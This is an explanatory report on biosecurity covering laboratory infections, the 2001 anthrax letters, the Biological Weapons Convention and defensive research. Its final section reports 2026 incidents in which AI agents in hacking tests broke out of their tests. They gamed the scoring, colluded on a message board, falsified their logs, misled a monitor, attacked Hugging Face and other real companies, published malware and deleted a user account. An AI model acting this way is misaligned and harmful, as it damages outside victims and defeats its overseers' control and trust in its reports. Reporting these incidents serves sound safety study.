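*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of journals, databases and news reports. It reports 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Half of the infections involved a single type of salmonella, and 109 of those came from one outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Mistakes in following procedures caused 69 percent of the infections.

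A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review, over a period only about three years longer. Laboratories can hardly have become that much more dangerous in three years, so most of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers searched and what they counted.

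Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list, 11 came from research or university laboratories and four from vaccine plants. They count Pirbright as research, although the leaking pipe served the vaccine plant. Only two of the 16 seem to have come from units set up to deal with biological attack: Dugway and a CDC bioterrorism laboratory that had an anthrax accident in 2014. Neither led to a known infection. The Lanzhou release alone infected far more people than all the other escapes on the list.

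Biodefense accidents have killed people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases involving especially dangerous pathogens. In one, a worker at VECTOR, a Russian institute, died in 2004 after a needle accident with Ebola. The paper's categories need checking, though, because it also puts the Birmingham laboratory under biodefense and lists smallpox as a bacterial disease.

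All these numbers are minimums. Manheim and Lewis explain that accidents go unreported because workers expect blame, laboratories fear losing funds, and governments worry about their reputations. Most of the incidents they found became known only in retrospect, often because someone else revealed them. An earlier review that relied on medical journals found only three of their 71 events. Some laboratory infections also go unrecognized because nobody can tell whether a technician caught a common disease at work or elsewhere.

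Canadian figures suggest how many laboratory infections are missing from the reviews. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada in 22 years, while *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents that led to infection in six years. Canada has a national system for reporting laboratory incidents, but infections in most countries reach the reviews only if someone publishes them.

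Many reported accidents also hurt nobody. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 Americans had clearance to work with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins in 2010. If that number had been the same throughout the period, there would have been roughly one reported infection for every 7,000 years of work. Nobody can calculate a worldwide rate, because the number of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens is unknown. In 2008 the United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest safety level.

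## What did the 2001 anthrax letters show about insiders?

Repairing drains and checking disinfectant can prevent accidents but can't stop an employee who wants to cause harm. Federal investigators concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked in the Army's biodefense program for more than 20 years, was such an employee. Critics have found weaknesses in the case against him, but several of its lessons about insiders hold even if he was innocent.

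### From the letters to one flask

The letters went out from Princeton, New Jersey, in two batches. Those postmarked September 18 went to the television journalist Tom Brokaw and the New York Post, and those postmarked October 9 went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter probably reached American Media, a publishing company in Florida, but nobody found it. The notes inside carried the date of the September 11 attacks and read as if Islamist terrorists had written them.

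The letters killed five people, none of them a named recipient: Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at a Washington mail center; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. According to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, 20 of the 22 people infected either handled mail or were exposed at workplaces that contaminated mail had passed through. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Washington mail center stayed closed for more than two years.

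The first real clue was that all the anthrax in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Department of Justice identified 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held the strain before the attacks.

The FBI took until 2007 to find the right laboratory. A technician who grew spores from the letters noticed that a few colonies looked different from the rest. Scientists traced the differences to genetic mutations, and contractors developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the FBI collected 1,070 samples from the laboratories that held the strain. Eight contained all four mutations, and records linked all eight to one flask, labeled RMR-1029, which Ivins kept in a cold room at the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland.

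In the weeks before the mailings, fourteen people could enter the suite that housed the flask. Investigators also went back to 1997, when Ivins created the stock, and found that as many as 377 people had since had access to containment suites in the two buildings concerned, although some may have been counted twice. Ivins had also sent samples to other institutions. Investigators compared work records, alibis and technical skills, and eventually ruled out everyone but him.

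The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. Ivins spent more than 31 hours in the suite on evenings and weekends in September 2001, but less than nine in the first seven months of that year combined. He had no alibi for either mailing. He habitually drove long distances to mail packages under false names, and the Princeton mailbox stood outside the offices of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college.

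The alleged motive is especially uncomfortable for biodefense. Ivins had devoted his career to an anthrax vaccine program that was failing, and he feared it would end. After the letters, the department wrote, the program was "suddenly rejuvenated". If this account is right, he attacked the public partly to show that it needed the vaccine. Money seems to have mattered less. *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011) reports that Ivins told the FBI he had received $6,000 in vaccine royalties and shared it with colleagues.

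### A suspect who advised the investigation

The FBI needed anthrax experts, and Ivins was one of the best in the country. In October 2001 his institute received the powder from the Daschle letter. He analyzed it and reported that the spores were extremely pure and were not "garage" spores. In its case against him, the Justice Department later cited this opinion as evidence that the spores came from a sophisticated laboratory.

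Ivins had other opportunities to influence the inquiry. He supplied samples of his own stocks for the FBI's collection, and he repeatedly tried to shift suspicion onto colleagues. A few months after the attacks, he tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only in the area where he worked, and cleaned it up without reporting it. According to GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), laboratories had to ship their samples for the collection to Ivins's institute, where military scientists prepared them for comparison.

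An innocent man could have done most of these things. Ivins told a friend years later that he had thought he was helping the FBI until it turned on him in 2005. But the arrangement was risky whoever mailed the letters. Almost everyone who understood anthrax well enough to advise the FBI had also worked with it, so the bureau was almost bound to consult possible suspects. It brought in 29 laboratories, which made it harder for any one scientist to control the results. It could also have kept the comparison samples at a site not under suspicion.

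### How strong is the case against Ivins?

Ivins killed himself before any trial, so the scientific evidence was never tested in court. The closest substitute was a review, requested by the FBI, by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The committee's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it. The committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "not as definitive as stated".

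The same four mutations could have arisen separately in different stocks. The less often ordinary laboratory growth produces all four, the stronger a match is as evidence of where the spores came from. The FBI had not explored this rigorously, although a team of scientists it consulted in 2007 had raised much the same concern. When GAO looked at the case in 2014, researchers still did not understand the mutations well enough to judge how strong this evidence was.

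GAO found that the genetic tests generally worked, but that nobody had established how much statistical confidence the results deserved. One of the four contractors had skipped a standard step in checking its test. The FBI had also not controlled closely enough how laboratories took their samples. Sampling mattered because the mutants made up only a small part of the stock. A sample from a flask containing all four mutants could miss one by chance and test negative, so more stocks may have matched than the tests suggested. The FBI accepted GAO's recommendations for future cases. GAO took no position on who mailed the letters.

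The same uncertainty affects one of the department's more damaging accusations. In April 2002 Ivins submitted a sample, supposedly from RMR-1029, that lacked the mutations. The FBI said he had deliberately sent the wrong spores. Ivins called it an innocent mistake, and the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence for a different source was weaker than the department had stated. *The FBI Responds To "The Anthrax Files"* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) points out that Ivins had offered his spores for testing in December 2001. The FBI initially rejected a sample he submitted in February 2002 because it was in the wrong kind of tube, but it later proved to be a close match. The FBI replied that he had provided the matching samples before he realized that the mutations could incriminate him, which would also explain his conduct.

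The significance of Ivins's late nights is also open to dispute. Wiser and Detzel reported that he often worked late elsewhere in the Army complex and that, according to colleagues, he was running animal experiments at the time. The FBI answered that his time alone in the containment suite was unusual. That answers the point about working late elsewhere better than the point about the experiments. The Justice Department acknowledged that he had recorded checks on mice on five of the nights before the second mailing, but said the checks would not have taken nearly as long as he spent there.

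Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and none of the fibers matched anything from their searches. Late in its work, the National Research Council committee received limited information about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. Some tests had found traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and nobody could grow the bacterium. The committee wanted a fuller review. The Department of Justice had found no link between al Qaeda and the letters.

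The US Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* says that "the totality of the investigative process" decided the case, and that science alone rarely solves one. This is a reasonable reply to the NAS committee, which did not examine the interviews, e-mails or work records. But the rest of the case depended heavily on the science. Investigators could concentrate on so few people because of the flask, and they excluded some of those people for lacking the time or skill to prepare the powder. The committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill that took.

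The public evidence still points to Ivins more strongly than to anyone else. A jury might have convicted him, but a competent defense would have had plenty of grounds to challenge the case.

### The warnings that officials missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel of nine experts to study Ivins's psychiatric history for lessons on preventing another attack. According to CBS News' *Panel*, their 2011 report found that Ivins had left this history off his annual medical forms. But he had signed several waivers that would have let officials see his records, and he had named a psychiatrist who treated him about a year before the Army hired him in 1980. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her notes.

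The panel concluded that Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and therefore from working with anthrax. When the attacks happened, a psychiatrist who had treated him in 1978 immediately wondered whether he was responsible, according to Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). She had not seen him for two decades. Colleagues who saw him deteriorate in his final months at the institute did not report it.

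The problem persisted for years after the attacks. The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, the same month he first admitted to the FBI that some of the spores in RMR-1029 were his own. In March 2005 he told agents that he had been diagnosed with paranoid personality disorder. He spent several months of that year away from the containment suites, but the Army did not revoke his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home.

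The panel was not entirely independent. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant, and the bureau supplied the case files and paid $38,000 toward the members' expenses. The panel judged that Ivins was "psychologically disposed" to mail the letters, but this adds little to the case against him because the members already knew whom the FBI blamed. The panel's findings about vetting are more reliable because they concern what was on the forms and whether anyone followed it up, and they would matter even if somebody else mailed the letters.

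It is much harder to say what vetting should look for. Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute, looked more suspicious than Ivins for a while. He had boasted that he knew how to weaponize anthrax, had commissioned a study of an attack by mail, and had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. He was innocent and had never had access to the area where Ivins kept the flask. The government later paid him a settlement worth $4.6 million over leaks about him. The department's summary describes 18 other people with suspicious skills, grudges or connections, and investigators excluded all of them too.

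Screening strict enough to stop everyone like Ivins would therefore also stop many people like Hatfill. Employers who treat any psychiatric history as disqualifying may also encourage staff to hide it, as Ivins did. The panel did not try to profile bioterrorists, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no panel member believed such a profile exists. The Defense Department later imposed stricter rules on its own laboratories, as *Pathogen Security* describes.

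Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the RMR-1029 flask that Ivins had not logged, and his records did not account for about 220 milliliters of the original liter. Better records would have helped only a little, because even perfect ones might not have revealed a theft. The spores in the letters did not come straight from the flask, so if it was the source, someone had used a sample to grow more. Because bacteria multiply, a thief can take a trace and leave the stock looking untouched. Someone who steals a computer file by copying it also leaves the owner with the original.

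### More laboratories and more people with access

The United States responded to the letters by greatly expanding the kind of work that its own investigators said had produced them. Federal spending on biodefense rose steeply. The National Academies counted two American laboratories able to handle the most dangerous pathogens before 1990 and five before the 2001 attacks. GAO counted 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned. Universities, state health departments and private companies now had such laboratories, as did the federal government.

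Growth at the next safety level down is harder to measure. In 2008, 1,362 laboratories were registered at that level, but there is no reliable earlier figure because no federal agency was responsible for tracking the total. In 2007, The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps* reported that 17 federal agencies were funding research at the top two levels.

The figures for staff are less reliable. In 2002, Congress passed the main law regulating select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories and cleared staff may possess. There seems to be no comparable count of people with access before then. About 10,600 people had clearance in 2010. Members at a later House hearing heard that the select agent program oversaw almost 4,000 people in 276 laboratories. Either the number of people with access had fallen a great deal or the two figures count different things, so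 it would be a mistake to assume that number has kept growing since 2001.

Critics argue that this expansion created more potential insiders. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* warned Congress that terrorists or others with malicious intent could use such laboratories to acquire or develop harmful agents. The alleged motive makes the expansion look worse, because if Ivins wanted to rescue his field, the expansion gave him what he wanted.

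GAO attributed the growth to the spread of new natural diseases as well as to the letters. *Bioattribution Needs a Coherent International Approach to Improve Global Biosecurity* credits US programs with stockpiles of medical countermeasures and better emergency response, but warns that insiders remain a threat. Supporters at the House hearing argued that research on select agents produces vaccines and diagnostic tests that save lives.

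The attacks show why these improvements are valuable. Doctors mistook some of the first skin infections for spider bites. Senate staff opened the Daschle letter on October 15, but the mail center that had handled it stayed open until October 21, the day Morris died. Curseen died the next day. Faster detection and treatment might have saved both men, whether the attacker was an American scientist or a foreign terrorist.

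But training doctors to recognize the disease, stockpiling antibiotics and closing contaminated buildings sooner create almost no new insiders. The extra risk needs justifying mainly for work that requires the live agent. The government had no good way to judge whether that risk was justified while the number of laboratories was growing. GAO found the early lack of a national strategy understandable, given the urgency after the attacks, but in 2007 there was still no agency responsible for determining the risks of the expansion.

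## Can defensive weapons research provoke the threat it prepares for?

After 2001, other governments could see that the United States was greatly expanding its work on anthrax and similar agents, but they could not be sure why. Federal biodefense spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, according to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. Most biodefense work, such as building detectors and training emergency crews, is hard to mistake for a weapons program. Threat-assessment research is much easier to misread, because it involves making or testing a weapon, or part of one, to learn what an enemy could do.

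### A treaty that depends on intent

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 189 member states by November 2026 (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the kind and the amount. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

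Under the first part, a country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. An inspector who finds a flask of spores can measure how much it holds, but needs other evidence to work out what the spores are for.

Research is even harder to judge, because Article I does not mention it. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators removed that ban, along with provisions for on-site inspection. In 1970, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg tried to find features that separate offensive from defensive research. He recalls in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that his verdict on an experiment depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's whole program, which he admitted was circular.

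For example, scientists at the Russian institute VECTOR combined genetic material from two viruses. VECTOR's officials said they were trying to make a better vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet program who had moved to the West, said the vaccine was a cover story for weapons work. US Army scientists were using very similar methods to develop vaccines, and one of them had traveled to Siberia to give a talk about this work. Observers therefore could not tell from the experiment alone who was right.

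This uncertainty creates a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another. The second state then arms itself, and both end up less safe. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker applied this idea to biodefense, arguing that governments tend to react to a rival's capabilities because its intentions are hard to read.

Even a vaccine can look threatening, since it would also protect an army that planned to use the disease as a weapon. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American forces captured Iraqi soldiers who had antibodies against anthrax. The discovery was reportedly one reason the US military began to worry about an anthrax attack. Iraq did turn out to have a biological weapons program, so such suspicion is sometimes justified.

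### The Soviet program

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own program at the end of 1971, a few months before their country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony for the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, founded in 1973 and known to outsiders as a state pharmaceutical complex developing vaccines. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were standby plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

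Biopreparat was an offensive program with a peaceful cover from the beginning, and the treaty's allowance for protective work made that cover more believable.

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that was hard to disprove from abroad because people do catch anthrax that way. American analysts already suspected a military compound in the city, because satellite photographs from the mid-1970s showed tall incinerator stacks, cold stores, animal pens and a double barbed-wire fence. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could investigate on the ground only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

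By then the program had come to light in other ways. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991 to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Senior Russian officials have since gone back to calling it strictly defensive, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

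### Did suspicion of the United States sustain it?

Alibek wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans were just hiding their program better. They had some reason to think so, because the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After the announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The CIA also disobeyed Nixon's order to destroy all biological weapons stocks and kept a small collection of germs and toxins, which came to light in 1975.

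Historians of the program have given different accounts of how much the false messages mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argued in their 2012 history that Soviet officials seem to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing the same (reported in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg testified that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and found no reference to the messages in Central Committee papers. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The messages may also have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax without being the reason it kept a weapons program.

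Other explanations for the program seem stronger. It began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. Zilinskas adds that Soviet biology had fallen behind by the early 1970s, and that scientists promised military benefits to get support for genetic engineering. The papers that would show how the leadership reached its decision are still secret.

The false messages described an offensive program, so even if they did enlarge the Soviet program, they are poor evidence that defensive research provokes rivals. The Soviet Union had also been able to learn from a real American offensive program. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet weapons research after 1972 had a forerunner in the American program before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Soviet suspicion of the United States was real, but nobody has shown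 that American biodefense kept the Soviet program going.

### Three secret American projects

On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret threat-assessment projects:

- Clear Vision, run for the CIA, rebuilt a small Soviet germ bomb and tested how it performed, using harmless microbes.
- Bacchus, run by a Defense Department agency, set up a small production plant with commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. It too produced only harmless microbes.
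- Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had already described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

A defender had good reason to want to know these things. In the case of Jefferson, Russia had promised in 2000 to share a sample of its strain and then refused. But the Army's infectious-disease institute, where Bruce Ivins worked, had earlier declined to repeat the Russian experiment because that might breach the treaty. The Defense Department gave Jefferson final approval in October 2001, about six weeks after the newspaper report.

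The Bush administration argued that all three projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. This argument works fairly well for Jefferson, and Enemark accepts that it is probably the fairer reading, since the project would copy a known threat to develop protection. He considers Bacchus questionable at best because, although its microbes were harmless, the United States had assembled almost everything needed to produce a weapon.

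Enemark thinks Clear Vision is the most likely of the three to have broken the treaty, because the second part of Article I makes no exception for protective purposes. He points out that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, said the rule on delivery devices was deliberately stricter because countries could otherwise have built all the parts of a weapon in the name of defense.

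Leonard's reading seems better. A government lawyer could reply that engineers designed this copy for testing, not for war, but that would make the second part of Article I depend on intent as well and leave the treaty with almost no absolute prohibition.

The argument resumed in February 2004, when George Korch, deputy director of a new federal biodefense center, gave a talk at a military workshop on pest control. One of his slides summarized the center's threat-assessment tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leitenberg, Leonard and Richard Spertzel criticized the plans in a 2004 commentary, *Biodefense crossing the line*. The critics were well informed, since Leonard had negotiated the treaty and Spertzel had worked at the Army's institute before hunting for biological weapons in Iraq. Enemark agreed that Korch's list could equally describe an offensive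 program.

Gerald Parker, who directed a related program at the Department of Homeland Security, said the center would not make germs more dangerous just to answer "what-if" questions, but might if it had validated information that somebody else had already done so. This sensible limit partly answers Tucker's main objection, that defenders cannot predict which weapons an enemy will invent. They tend to assume the enemy would approach a problem as they would, and may create dangers that nobody else was working on. But foreign governments could not see the intelligence that was supposed to justify each experiment, so the limit did little to reassure them.

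### How other countries reacted

Foreign criticism of the three projects was mild. Iran and China raised indirect objections at treaty talks in Geneva, while Germany and Australia defended the United States. But the attacks of September 11 came a week after the newspaper report and drew attention away from it, so the mild response doesn't prove that other governments were unconcerned. Leitenberg writes that Chinese officials seem to have already believed that the United States had an offensive program.

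The projects probably did more damage to American credibility. A European official worried that they would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as legitimate biodefense. In July 2002 an Indian defense official said his country had tested some biological and chemical agents to develop safeguards, and that "no convention stops us from doing that". This may well have been true, and nothing shows that he was following the American example. Two months earlier the United States had accused Cuba, without publishing any evidence, of at least a limited offensive research effort. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had secretly carried out the same three projects.

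There is no good public evidence that any country started or expanded a weapons program because of these projects. Leitenberg expected the growth of biodefense to renew other states' interest in biological weapons, but he acknowledged that he could not yet confirm this. He did think that American officials had helped interest al Qaeda in biological weapons, though through public warnings rather than research.

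### Ways to reassure other countries

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they extended the declarations to cover biodefense programs and vaccine plants. Enemark found that few members filed declarations and that most of the declarations were of poor quality. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also found that many declarations were closed to the public, few people analyzed them, and their accuracy and completeness were in doubt.

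The United States had presented its declarations as a model for others, but they left out all three secret projects. They covered only some of the work by the Defense Department and its contractors, and none by other agencies. Tucker proposed that the United States list every biodefense project, including classified ones, but leave out the technical details. Other governments could then have learned that it was testing its vaccine against a modified strain without learning how to make the strain or whether the vaccine worked.

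Openness does not prevent every misunderstanding. In 2001 a campaign group accused German military scientists of making a germ resistant to antibiotics. But the strain had come from Sweden already carrying the resistance genes, which scientists had added as a routine laboratory marker. Because the work was open, outsiders could check the accusation and see that it was wrong.

The United States also relied on its own officials to decide whether projects were legal. Only Clear Vision went through an interagency review, which approved it over a State Department lawyer's objections. The National Security Council official responsible for biological weapons issues did not know about the other two projects. Reviewing every project might have stopped the weakest ones, but foreign governments have little reason to trust a secret American judgment about American intentions.

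Visits provide better evidence, if the host cooperates. In 1992 Russia agreed to give American and British inspectors access to its military biological sites. Talks on carrying out the agreement collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to inspectors in 2014. Western countries had more success at Biopreparat's former institutes, where they helped pay for the change to civilian work and could see what the scientists were doing.

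Inspectors can find it hard to interpret what they see, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had declared a site called Al-Hakam as an animal feed factory. UN inspectors first visited in 1991 and found a remote desert complex with guard towers, underground cold stores and elaborate air filters. They could not agree on what it was for. In 1994 they found that Iraq's explanations did not fit the equipment, but staff at their headquarters still disagreed for months. Spertzel, their chief biological inspector, said most of the evidence was fragmentary and made sense only when they combined it. Iraq's declaration was false, but it gave the inspectors specific claims to check.

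The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, and in April 2001 the chairman proposed a compromise text. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, it would have required members to declare the facilities that could most easily switch to weapons work, with random visits to some of them. It also provided for investigations of suspicious outbreaks. The United States rejected the text that July. American officials said inspections would not catch cheaters, would burden drug companies and could expose biodefense secrets.

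The first of these objections is serious, because a determined government can hide a small laboratory. But investigators with a right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have made the story about bad meat much harder to maintain. The protocol would also have revealed more about American work, because it would have required members to declare any chamber of five cubic meters or more for testing airborne germs. The US Army had two such chambers, of 70 and 155 cubic meters, and had declared neither. The worry about secrets was therefore well founded, but some of those secrets were what made other countries suspicious.

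Members agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again. By the end of August 2026 they had provisionally accepted 93.5 percent of a draft report on strengthening the treaty, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A deal was further off than that figure suggests, because every country has to accept the whole report, and if any refuses, none is bound by the parts they have agreed. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes objections that Iran and Russia had raised at recent sessions. The United States had also questioned wording about legally binding measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process might collapse.

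The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. Adopting the draft would not change that immediately, because its only proposal on verification is a new working group to continue the discussion.

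## What happened when AI models were tested as attackers?

AI developers do their own form of threat-assessment research, in which they tell a model to attack a practice target to learn what a criminal might do with the model. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real organizations' systems during such tests.

Most of the tests worked like a game of capture the flag, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran them without classifiers, the filters that stop released models from helping with dangerous hacking.

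### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. In July OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and on a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task with software tools. Some had enough computing budget to run for days. The agents were told that only the specified flaw counted and that any other approach would fail.

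Many of the tasks unintentionally had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be attacked as specified, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they later discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join these discussions.

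OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes on an internal service for software packages, and some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

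On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weakness the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not realize that the agents had a message board or understand how much it mattered.

The attack on Hugging Face came from later runs, so stopping the June 27 run would not by itself have prevented it. A longer halt might have prevented it, because OpenAI had fixed one weakness but had not found out why its agents kept cooperating and looking for ways onto the internet.

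They did both again on July 8. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the main new message board over the next five days and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

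About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. By July 13 they had run their own commands on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and a machine that belonged to customers of two other companies.

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. METR says they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in the hope of fooling it. According to METR, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

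The two explanations overlap. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, added that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been social engineering (manipulating people to get access). METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that did so.

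The agents were more generous to each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. Agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small tests of this in about 7 percent of the records it examined. They seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer, since METR found little reasoning about deceiving people. But METR had too many records to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

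Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped abruptly, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data.

On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools detected unusual activity from agents in later tests, not from the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. Hugging Face had ended the attack a week before OpenAI learned that its models were responsible.

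### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching the records of 141,006 runs on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations by the time it published its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

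The search had missed some records, and in August, while collecting material for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result depends on how reliably the Claude model reviewed the transcripts, and one attacking model's written reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's monitors.

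All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had turned off the classifiers, but the models still had their safety training.

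- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven later attempts to give up failed too. It went on to break into another organization's machine and read one person's personal information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company. It downloaded user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
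- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.
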